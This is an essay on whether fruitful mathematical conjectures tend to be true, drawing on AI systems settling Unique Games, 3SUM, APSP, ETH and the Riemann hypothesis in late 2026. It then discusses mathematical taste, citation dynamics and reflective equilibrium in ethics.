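A set theorist can prefer V = L indefinitely, because ZFC will never refute it unless ZFC is inconsistent. Believing a conjecture is riskier, since someone may prove or refute it at any time. We can therefore ask whether the conjectures that yielded the most while they were open turned out to be true. For a long time there was little evidence, because conjectures that support a lot of work tend to be hard to settle. In October and November 2026, AI systems settled five such conjectures, proving two and refuting three.

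### Theorems that begin with "if"

Mathematicians use conjectures before they are proved. They prove *conditional results*, which are theorems that hold if some unproved conjecture is true. In number theory the usual assumption has been the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about the logarithmic integral, a formula that estimates the number of primes up to x. The claim is that the formula's error never grows much faster than √x. Up to a million, the formula gives about 78,628 primes and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130, well below the square root of a million, 1,000. The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes a similar claim about the primes in sequences that go up in equal steps, such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

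Computer scientists have relied in the same way on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Imagine a network in which we have to give every point one of a fixed list of colours. Each link carries a rule that pairs off the colours, so that the colour at one end dictates the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find. We try each colour for one point and follow the links to see what the others must be. This method breaks down when even the best colouring violates a few rules. Khot conjectured that, with a long enough list of colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one where no colouring obeys more than 1%. (A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions we can check quickly. Most computer scientists think there is no such method.)

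One consequence concerns Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm that always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. By 2005 Khot and others had proved that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

Such results can rest on more than one assumption. A 2023 theorem about a quantum version of Max-Cut assumed both the Unique Games Conjecture and an unproved inequality. In August 2026, *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) proved enough of the inequality to remove that assumption. The Unique Games Conjecture remained an assumption for another two months.

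### What a consequence is worth as evidence

A conjecture can have many important consequences and still be false, because a theorem of the form "if C, then A" can hold even when C is false. In 1897 Franz Mertens considered the whole numbers up to x that have no repeated prime factor. He conjectured that, for every x above 1, the count of those with an even number of prime factors differs from the count of those with an odd number by less than √x. This would imply the Riemann hypothesis, which is about as important a consequence as a conjecture could have. Computer calculations had confirmed the conjecture for every x up to several billion before Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved it false in 1985.

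A small calculation makes the general point. Suppose we give a conjecture a 50% chance of being true and derive five consequences from it. If the conjecture is true, all five are certain. If it is false, each still has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that the conjecture is false and all five hold anyway is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.164. So if we check all five and they hold, the probability of the conjecture rises to

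0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.164) ≈ 0.75.

If even one consequence fails, the conjecture's probability drops to zero. Before we check anything, there is a 66.4% chance that the probability will end up at 0.75 and a 33.6% chance that it will end up at zero, which average out to the initial 0.5. Deriving consequences without checking them therefore leaves the probability at 0.5, even if we derive a hundred.

The increase in probability also depends on how surprising the consequences are. If each had a 99% chance of holding even if the conjecture were false, confirming all five raises the conjecture's probability only to 0.51. Confirming a single consequence that had just a 10% chance if the conjecture were false would raise it to 0.91. If the five are restatements of one another, we have made only one check, which at 80% raises the probability to 0.56. This gives a reason for Gödel's demand for verifiable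 consequences.

Deriving consequences from a conjecture is a weak test of it, because one of them might contradict something we already know. A conjecture that has survived years of such work has passed a number of small checks, as determinacy did when Martin checked his sets of degrees. But this helps only where the consequences bear on questions we can answer by other means.

### Consequences that came true without the hypothesis

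Mathematicians later proved several consequences of the generalised Riemann hypothesis without assuming it. The ternary Goldbach theorem is the statement that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, as 21 = 3 + 7 + 11. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood derived it, for all sufficiently large odd numbers, from a weak form of the hypothesis. Ivan Vinogradov managed without the hypothesis in 1937, but "sufficiently large" still left out an enormous range of numbers. In 1997 four mathematicians covered that range by assuming the generalised hypothesis, and in 2013 Harald Helfgott covered it without any unproved assumption. (Helfgott did use a large but finite part of the hypothesis, which David Platt had verified by computer.)

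Primality testing is a similar case. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for whether a number is prime. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a different test that achieves this whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Successes of this kind raised our imaginary conjecture to 0.75, but these two should have raised confidence in the hypothesis very little. Few mathematicians doubted the ternary Goldbach theorem, since larger odd numbers tend to be sums of three primes in more ways. And by 1980 there were fast primality tests that used random choices and almost never erred, so a fast test without random choices was no great surprise. If we put the chance of each result at 99% even if the hypothesis is false, confirming both raises a probability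 of 0.5 to 0.505.

One confirmed consequence of the generalised Riemann hypothesis is no evidence for it. As the previous section explained, 6 factorises in two different ways among the numbers a + b√−5. Other systems built from the square root of a negative number can also lack unique factorisation, and a whole number called the class number measures how far each system departs from it. Gauss conjectured, in effect, that only finitely many of these systems share any given class number. In 1918 Edmund Landau published a proof by Erich Hecke that this follows from the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn, building on work by Max Deuring and Louis Mordell, proved that it also follows if the hypothesis is false. Gauss's conjecture is therefore true whether or not the hypothesis is, so its truth is no evidence either way about the hypothesis.

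The best evidence for the original Riemann hypothesis was more direct. Riemann conjectured that infinitely many special points all lie on one line, and by 2021 Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked more than twelve trillion of them. Mertens's conjecture shows that even this sort of evidence can't be trusted completely.

### Five conjectures settled in two months

Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, heard on 11 September 2026 that OpenAI reportedly had a proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), he thought the first message was a joke. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October in a preprint titled *The Unique Games Theorem*, dated 23 September.

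*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of new methods from that release, gives the exact statement. For any ε and δ between 0 and ½, there is a fixed list of colours and a fast procedure that turns logical formulas into networks. If a formula can be made true, some colouring of its network obeys at least a share 1 − ε of the rules; otherwise, no colouring obeys more than a share δ. Telling these two kinds of network apart is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be made true, which is a standard NP-hard problem. The version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, has 475 files. The complexity theorist Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood the proof.

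Two of the refuted conjectures concern everyday tasks. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method takes n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and the hypothesis was again that no method could lower the exponent.

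On 5 October Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered both. Their algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying method, which the two authors simplified and strengthened. Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm saves about 1% of the work on a list of a million numbers, and it would save half only on a list of roughly 10³⁷⁶. The hypotheses are nevertheless false, because they ruled out any fixed improvement in the exponent, however tiny.

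The exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, is about 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether all of them can hold at once. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced one that takes

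2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where the O allows for a constant factor. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, whatever c is. It does so very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is still 0.97 for a million variables. An Anthropic model had independently found an algorithm of this kind on 16 October, with no human input, as Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records.

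The last of the five was the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on 20 November with the help of internal Claude models. Theorems that had assumed the hypothesis became unconditional the same day.

### Why experts had believed the false ones

About two years earlier, the complexity theorist Bill Gasarch wrote down why people believed the three hypotheses that later failed. He left the note unpublished until 1 November 2026, when it appeared in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow. The note is valuable because he wrote it without hindsight.

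He points out that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which he calls worth noting though not mathematical evidence. Beyond that, he offers his own opinion. He wished for something like the Cook–Levin theorem, which he thinks gives a better reason to believe that there is no fast method for satisfiability problems in general. According to that theorem, a fast method for them would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions we can check quickly, so a great many separate failures to find such methods would all have been avoidable. For 3SUM, he knew of only fifteen to twenty equivalent problems.

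Gasarch rightly does not mention how many results rested on the hypotheses. Nearly all of those results were lower bounds on the number of steps a task takes, and nobody could prove them without the hypotheses. In terms of the earlier calculation, researchers had derived a great many consequences and checked hardly any. The closest thing to a check was a set of proofs that certain restricted types of algorithm, which do not include the new algorithms, cannot beat the textbook methods.

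Failed attempts count as evidence, but their weight depends on how likely people were to miss a faster algorithm if there was one. In hindsight, this was quite likely. Claude's method modifies a way of multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, so that it computes only the entries needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other algebraic identities, without success. Six weeks after their paper, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a solution for 3SUM that takes about five pages and uses little more than repeated subtraction and hashing. Its approach also refutes a related hypothesis about sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms. Simplifying an algorithm is easier than finding the first one, but people seem to have missed a faster algorithm partly because they hadn't tried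 the right combinations of known ideas.

Links between the hypotheses also made researchers more confident in them. Researchers had shown that if either the 3SUM hypothesis or the APSP hypothesis is true, then a problem about finding triangles in sparse networks must be hard. The hardness of the triangle problem was therefore the safest belief of the three, since it needed only one of the other two to be right. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that many people came to regard the problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. But the links also meant that a fast enough algorithm for the triangle problem would refute both hypotheses, and this is how both were refuted. Maddy counts the connection between determinacy and large cardinals as evidence for each, but 3SUM and APSP were also connected, and both hypotheses were false.

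The Unique Games Conjecture had been at least as productive, yet experts disagreed about whether it was true. Aaronson writes that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent years trying to prove it, never doubted it, while many of her colleagues did. Evidently those colleagues did not take its many consequences as proof. OpenAI's release also contained proofs of the conjecture's main applications, including the one about Max-Cut, that do not rely on it. If somebody had found these proofs ten years earlier, they would have been good evidence for the conjecture, because a doubter had no strong reason to expect them.

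Gasarch believed all four of the conjectures from computer science and counts himself "1-for-4". The only one that turned out to be true was the one experts had argued about. Four cases are too few to conclude that controversy is a good sign, but they give little reason to trust consensus either. Individual records are mixed too. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture because it would imply that quantum computers have no dramatic advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about large amounts of random data. An AI system proved it in November, and Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, jokes that the correct prediction is a reason to listen to its author more. A month earlier, OpenAI had settled another question Aaronson helped pose, about building quantum operations, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected.

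### What was left after the refutations

Most of the work that rested on the false hypotheses consists of reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B turns any instance of A into an instance of B, so that a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A. While people thought that A was hard, they used reductions to argue that B must be hard too. But the reduction is correct whether or not A is hard, and if B turns out to be easy, we can use the reduction to solve A.

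Alman and Vassilevska Williams developed a new algorithm for multiplying certain long, thin matrices. They used known reductions, some slightly modified, to extend the improvement to triangle problems and from there to 3SUM and APSP. Further reductions extend it to problems such as comparing two labelled trees, which biologists use for RNA structures. Researchers had built most of these reductions to explain why nobody could find faster algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the outcome "a great success for fine-grained complexity", the field that had adopted the hypotheses.

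The lower bounds did worse. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, calls those that depended on 3SUM or APSP "vacuous". Refuting a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It only removes a reason for believing them. Fischer looked for another reason to believe the lower bounds, and for many geometric problems found one that required almost no change to the proofs.

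One example is moving a long rod through parallel walls with small gaps. The rod is too long to turn between the walls, so it can get through only if a straight line passes through a gap in each. In 1995 Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars used three evenly spaced walls. Gaps at positions a, c and b then line up exactly when a + b = 2c, which is a form of 3SUM, so a fast way to plan the rod's movements would solve 3SUM quickly. Fischer adds a fourth wall. Four gaps line up when their positions are evenly spaced, like 5, 7, 9 and 11, so the problem now includes finding an evenly spaced run of four in a set of numbers, the kind of run that Erdős and Turán studied. For numbers up to N, nobody knows how to do this in N^(2−ε) steps. Assuming that nobody can, even for some longer run, Fischer recovers the lower bounds for nineteen problems. The method does not cover the simplest of the geometric problems,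 deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, do something similar for the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). They use a weaker assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, that no algorithm decides whether a formula of length L is satisfiable in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are not fast enough to contradict it. One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point once in a network with no crossing links. A known reduction turns a formula of size s into such a network with about s² points, so if the formula needs nearly 2^s steps, a network with n points needs nearly 2^√n. ETH let researchers rule out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, whereas the older assumption lets them rule out exponents of n^(½−ε). Brunner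 and colleagues rederive many other bounds with the same small loss, though they cannot recover distinctions as fine as a factor of log n in the exponent.

These repairs derive the old consequences from new assumptions, which are also unproved. The main reason to believe the new assumptions is again that nobody has found a faster algorithm, though Fischer adds that the technique behind the 3SUM result does not seem to extend easily to runs of four. The assumption about formulas claims less than ETH and is safer in that respect, but Brunner and colleagues still include a section on what to assume if it fails too.

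### Truth and worth

Five cases are too few to show how often a much-used conjecture is true, and the larger counts don't show it either. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of 372 results were counterexamples.

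But the share of counterexamples is not the share of conjectures that were false, because on some problems nobody had conjectured an answer, and ETH was refuted by an algorithm rather than a counterexample. The problems that AI systems solved are also not a random sample of those they tried, which for OpenAI's model numbered about 4,000. To learn whether fruitful conjectures are more likely to be true, we would have to compare them with barren ones that had seemed equally plausible beforehand, and none of these counts does that.

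Fischer thinks the truth of a hypothesis matters less than people suppose. On this view, hypotheses about hardness are signposts that show researchers where not to look, and a good one also marks the limits of current techniques. The 3SUM hypothesis was a good signpost, because people who wanted a faster way to plan the movements of a rod could see from it that they would first have to find a faster way to solve 3SUM. It was worse at marking the limits of current techniques, because the algebra that Claude used was more than forty years old.

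Only part of a conjecture's value depends on its truth. If the Riemann hypothesis had been false, the theorems that assumed it would have lost most of their interest, just as the lower bounds from 3SUM did. The reductions kept their value, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams needed them to refute the hypothesis that had inspired many of them. Anyone who judged 3SUM a good thing to build a theory around was right. But a researcher in 2025 who cited the size of the theory as a reason to believe the hypothesis would have been making a mistake, and the same reasoning would have been a mistake for the Unique Games Conjecture, even though that conjecture is true.

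## What can make an idea look more fruitful than it is?

Most complexity theorists would still say that the theory around 3SUM was worth building, because of what it led to. But judging an idea by its results can mislead, because the people who like the idea usually decide which results matter and also do most of the work that produces them. It is also hard to tell when a favoured idea has failed, since even a good idea may produce nothing for decades.

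### Who decides which results matter?

In the second half of the nineteenth century, many leading algebraists studied invariants. An invariant is an expression in a polynomial's coefficients that keeps its value under certain changes of variable. For ax² + bxy + cy², one invariant is b² − 4ac. If we replace x by x + y, the coefficients become a, 2a + b and a + b + c. The invariant is then (2a + b)² − 4a(a + b + c), which still equals b² − 4ac.

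Longer polynomials have more invariants, along with related expressions called covariants. In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that for polynomials in two variables a finite list always generates all the rest. For degree five the list has 23 entries. James Joseph Sylvester and Fabian Franklin published tables up to degree ten in 1879. By the compilers' standards, the theory was very fruitful. Then in 1890 Hilbert proved that a finite list exists for any number of variables, without calculating one. Younger algebraists wanted more theorems like Hilbert's, and within a generation few of them had any use for the tables, although the entries were still correct.

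The philosopher James McAllister would not find this surprising. McAllister, in *Mathematical Beauty and the Evolution of the Standards of Mathematical Proof*, treats beauty as a value that observers project onto things according to their own criteria. If the worth of a theorem is anything like that, the friends of an idea will always find its results valuable. (V = L looks splendid to anyone who mainly wants answers.)

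The best reply is to look for results that matter to people with different tastes. In 1922 Louis Mordell conjectured that a large class of equations, including x⁴ + y⁴ = 17, have only finitely many solutions in fractions. Mordell disliked the abstract style of geometry that spread after the Second World War, and in 1964 he wrote a hostile review of a book on such equations by Serge Lang, who had adopted that style. Carl Ludwig Siegel, another eminent number theorist, wrote to Mordell to agree, and compared Lang to a pig loose in a beautiful garden. In 1983 Gerd Faltings proved Mordell's conjecture by methods that rely heavily on the abstract geometry. Supporters of that geometry had not chosen the problem to suit themselves, because an opponent had posed it some forty years before the quarrel.

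Applications in other fields can serve the same purpose. In 1910 Alfréd Haar showed how to build functions out of simple steps. Fourier series build them out of waves but sometimes fail to converge, even for a continuous function, and Haar wanted a system that would converge for every continuous function. In the 1980s his steps turned out to be the simplest example of wavelets. Engineers use wavelets to compress images, and they don't have to care about Haar's question to do so.

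Passing either test is stronger evidence for an idea than failing it is against one, because plenty of good mathematics has no application and solves no famous old problem.

### Does taste predict success or follow it?

McAllister (1989) also traces aesthetic standards to an induction over past science, and *Beauty and revolution in science* (McAllister 1996) develops the idea at book length. According to this "aesthetic induction", a scientific community notices which features its successful theories have shared, such as symmetry or being easy to picture, and comes to find those features beautiful. A revolution occurs when scientists adopt a theory that breaks with the established standards. If the new theory does well, tastes gradually adjust to it.

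Complex numbers fit this pattern. Cardano found them useless and Descartes called them imaginary, but in a poll by David Wells published in 1990, readers of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* rated e^(iπ) = −1 the most beautiful of 24 theorems.

If McAllister is right, past success shapes taste, but taste can still predict success. Someone who has learned from many melons what a ripe one smells like can choose well at the market. The prediction is good as long as future successes resemble past ones. It should be least reliable for ideas unlike anything that has worked before, which are the ones where we most want guidance.

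The theory also gives a reason to distrust admiration for an idea that has already succeeded. Mathematicians who now find complex numbers beautiful may do so because the numbers proved useful, so their opinion is no evidence that a sense of beauty could have picked out complex numbers in 1572. To show that, we would need to know what people found beautiful at the time.

In *Beauty in science*, Montano (2013) finds anomalies and inconsistencies in the aesthetic induction and proposes a revised version. One difficulty in mathematics is that success doesn't always lead people to find a proof beautiful. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. The proof settled a question from 1852, but many mathematicians still think it ugly.

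### Good ideas and crowded ones

When Hilbert presented his list of problems in 1900, he was one of the world's most eminent mathematicians, and solving one of them could make a career. The problems led to much important mathematics over the next century. Hilbert probably did choose well, but almost any list of his would have attracted able people who would have found something.

Attention can also build on itself. In Derek de Solla Price's model of "cumulative advantage", a paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and every later citation goes to one or the other by this rule. In the long run, the first paper's share of the citations is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. So half the time, luck alone gives one paper at least three times as many citations as the other.

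How often a paper is cited can also depend on who mentions it. In 1980 Eugene Garfield, a founder of citation analysis, published an article about papers that win recognition late. *Forsaking your own* (2025) found that Garfield's article had only 10 citations from other researchers by 2004, when Anthony van Raan published a paper on the same subject. Garfield's article then gained 187 more citations, about three quarters of them from papers that also cited van Raan.

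Institutions also distort citation counts. Hulek and Teschke, in *zbMATH Open as a tool for bibliographical studies*, compared journals that the editors of a large mathematical database had sorted by priority. Some lower-ranked journals had strikingly high citation rates, partly because they covered fields where people cite more, such as mathematical physics, and partly because they came from countries that closely tie the evaluation of scientists to citation figures. An AI model trained on citation counts will reflect these distortions.

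A simple correction is to divide results by effort. Suppose 500 mathematicians working on one theory produce 1,000 good results in ten years, while 10 working on another produce 60. The first theory looks far more fruitful, but it yields 0.2 results per person per year, compared with 0.6 for the second.

Even this comparison could mislead. The easiest results usually come first, so a crowded field may have a low average because it has used them up. A fashionable field may also attract the most able people, which would raise its average. Ideally, we would know what the same people could achieve with another year in each field. Assigning mathematicians to theories at random would help answer this, but they are unlikely to agree to it.

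### Favourites that faded

Bombelli's twenty-two years of work on imaginary numbers succeeded. William Rowan Hamilton spent the last twenty-two years of his life, from 1843, on quaternions, which extend them. A quaternion has the form a + bi + cj + dk, where i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1. The order of multiplication matters, since ij = k but ji = −k. Hamilton thought the discovery was as important for the nineteenth century as calculus had been for the seventeenth.

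Physicists mostly wanted only parts of the quaternion product. Multiplying i + 2j by 3i + j gives −5 − 5k. The −5 is the negative of what we now call the vectors' dot product, and −5k is their cross product. In the 1880s Josiah Willard Gibbs and Oliver Heaviside independently made these into two separate operations and discarded the rest. After a bad-tempered debate in the 1890s, vectors replaced quaternions in most of physics. Lord Kelvin called quaternions "an unmixed evil" to those who had touched them. They came back into use in 1985, when Ken Shoemake showed how to animate smooth rotations with them on a computer. A quaternion describes a rotation with four numbers instead of the nine in a matrix.

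Catastrophe theory rose and fell faster. It describes how a smooth change in conditions can cause a sudden jump in a system. René Thom, who had won a Fields Medal for earlier work, presented the theory in a book in 1972. His central result was that in a wide class of systems with at most four varying conditions, the jumps typically take one of only seven forms. Christopher Zeeman applied these forms to stock-market crashes, prison riots and the behaviour of a dog that is both angry and frightened, which may switch abruptly from attack to flight. The press took up the theory, and papers multiplied. In 1977 and 1978 Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler argued that many of the applications in biology and social science relied on quantities nobody had measured and made predictions that were vague or wrong. The enthusiasm soon faded. But Thom's theorem is still true, and it works well in optics,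 where it classifies bright curves like the one sunlight makes inside a cup.

We know about these disappointments because Hamilton and Thom were famous and because their ideas partly survived. Histories of mathematics rarely include obscure failures, so they make such devotion look more rewarding than it is.

The remedy is to start from a list that somebody drew up in advance. Hilbert's list, unlike his reputation, preserves problems that were solved early, such as the third, which Max Dehn solved within a year or so, and ones that most mathematicians now consider too vague to settle, such as the fourth. Prize citations, grant applications and old conference programmes could serve the same purpose if someone followed up every entry.

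### How long should we wait?

Haar's paper is what van Raan called a "sleeping beauty", one that attracts little notice for years and then a great deal. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, in Works in Progress, recounts van Raan's estimate that about 0.01% of papers are like this, but it depended on somewhat arbitrary thresholds for how long and how completely a paper must be overlooked.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, did without thresholds. They took the 22.4 million papers in the Web of Science database, from 1900 to 2011, that had at least one citation, and gave each a "beauty coefficient". To calculate it, we plot a paper's citations year by year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. If c_t is the number of citations in year t, ℓ_t is the height of the line in that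 year, and m is the peak year, then

B = the sum of (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), from t = 0 to t = m.

A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak scores zero. One that has no citations until year 50, when they peak at 100, scores 2 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2,450. That score would have ranked fourteenth among the 22.4 million papers.

Ke and colleagues found that the scores of sleeping beauties and other papers form a continuous range, and that delayed recognition is more common than earlier work had suggested. Mathematics was among the fields with the most papers in the top 0.1% of scores. The ten highest-scoring mathematics papers were little cited for 37 to 105 years. One of them is Haar's, which began to be widely cited in 1988. Of the top 1,000 papers in all fields, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Late recognition is therefore often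 fairly independent, because it comes from people who had no part in the original enthusiasm.

Some sleeping beauties may arise by chance. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists choose references at random, and one simulated paper was rarely cited for ten years and then took off. But chance does not easily explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, no paper's sleeping-beauty score exceeded 30, while the highest real score was 1,722. A model of cumulative advantage also produced scores well below that.

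A more serious problem is that a result can be widely recognized without being cited. Johan Jensen's 1906 paper on convex functions is fourth on the mathematics list, with an awakening in 2006, but Jensen's inequality had been in textbooks for decades by then. Hulek and Teschke point out that important theorems often become such common knowledge that nobody cites a source for them.

In Hulek and Teschke's data, which cover nearly 50 million references, even ordinary mathematical work is cited slowly. Cited works are almost 18 years old on average, and this figure has been rising since 1968. When citations are adjusted for the growth of the literature, more than half come over eight years after a paper appears. Hulek and Teschke conclude that the usual measures, which cover three or five years, miss the crucial period. They also see no meaningful way to use slower measures in career decisions,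 which can't wait that long.

Ten unfruitful years are therefore weak evidence against a mathematical idea. Anyone defending an unfruitful idea can mention Haar, but this is a poor defence without knowing how often neglected ideas later prove fruitful. The database that Ke and colleagues used contained another 12.8 million papers with no citations, or about 570 for every paper in the top 0.1% of sleeping beauties, though some of the uncited papers were recent.

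### What cheap proofs change

The release in which OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. At release, 42% came with a complete proof that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

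OpenAI also published the number of attempts, which histories of mathematics almost never include. The model solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each result took about 32 hours, including the failed attempts.

We could give a solver like this the same budget for problems in two rival theories, or for the same problems with and without a particular definition. Mathematicians would never agree to such an experiment. It would remove most of the effect of crowds, but not all, because the model learned its mathematics from a literature that covers popular ideas more thoroughly.

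But a simple count of results is now much weaker evidence that an idea is fruitful. At these rates, $100,000 would buy between 9 and 93 results, even including the cost of failures, and these rates are for problems that people had posed but not managed to solve. An enthusiast for a mediocre idea could ask for easier theorems and get many more.

Winners of the Fields Medal had raised a related worry a few weeks before the release. On 11 September, Tao and 24 others published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for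 new insight, and that ideas from AI would never reach their full potential without people to develop them. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. The human proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, is already too long for any one person to absorb fully. Nguyen expects that interpreting an AI system's output may take many mathematicians working together, and he doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw. He agrees with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but they disagree about whether understanding will follow when the answers come first.

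A result can now be cited and then superseded within weeks. In the October release, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the error in the count of primes is at most roughly x^(7/8) instead of √x. For x = 10¹⁶, that means about 10¹⁴ instead of 10⁸. Nobody had come close to a bound of this kind before. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving it without proving the whole hypothesis. Four other papers in the release already cited it. Forty-five days later, Alpöge and Claude made the bound obsolete by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

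An idea's consequences can thus appear on the same day as the idea. If that had happened with complex numbers, mathematicians might have accepted them a century or two sooner. But those four citations came from the model that had written the original paper, so they are weak evidence of its value to anyone else. Any lasting value is probably in the method, which includes a new sieve (a technique for counting primes), and mathematicians will have to study it to find out. How long that takes depends on them, and they now have far more proofs to read.

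Old problems are also becoming a weaker test of ideas. Faltings's proof was impressive evidence for abstract geometry partly because good mathematicians had failed for sixty years without it. If an AI model can solve such a problem in an afternoon, a proof that uses some favoured concept is only weak evidence for that concept. We would also have to see how much longer the model takes without the concept.

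## Do moral principles have consequences that can be checked?

A moral principle such as "keep your promises" has consequences, because together with the facts of a case it implies what somebody ought to do. To test the principle by its consequences, we would need some way to tell whether they are right without relying on the principle itself. People who argue about a moral principle often disagree about whether its consequences are correct, whereas mathematicians who argue about whether a theorem is worth having usually agree that it is true.

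### How reflective equilibrium resembles Russell's method

In 1955 Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting the two to fit each other. We drop a rule if it yields an inference we can't accept, and we drop an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called it reflective equilibrium. Rawls started from *considered judgments*, the ones people make when they are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that we then look for principles that fit these judgments and also explain and extend them. In the "wide" version, we compare rival principles and the philosophical arguments for each.

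Clarke-Doane, in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, points out that Russell's 1907 defence of axioms anticipates this method. The two match almost step by step:

| | Set theory | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Start from | theorems we are already sure of, such as 2 + 2 = 4 | considered judgments, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong |
| Look for | axioms that imply them | principles that imply them |
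| Derive | more theorems, ideally ones we can also prove without the axiom | more verdicts, ideally ones we would also reach without the principle |
| If a result looks wrong | give up the axiom or accept the result | give up the principle or accept the result |

Gödel's "verifiable" consequences belong in the third row. In the last row, ethics is more flexible than mathematics, where nobody would give up 2 + 2 = 4 to save an axiom. Rawls held that no judgment is immune to revision, however particular or general, and people do sometimes change their minds about a case because of a principle.

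### An example: does all suffering count equally?

The principle that equal amounts of suffering matter equally, whoever suffers, implies that a dentist who gives anaesthetic to rich patients but not to poor ones acts wrongly. Nearly everyone would agree without having heard of the principle, so this is a good candidate for a verifiable consequence. But the verdict also follows from the rival principle that only human suffering counts equally, and from a rule that dentists should treat their patients alike. We expected it anyway, as we did the ternary Goldbach theorem, and we learn little by confirming it.

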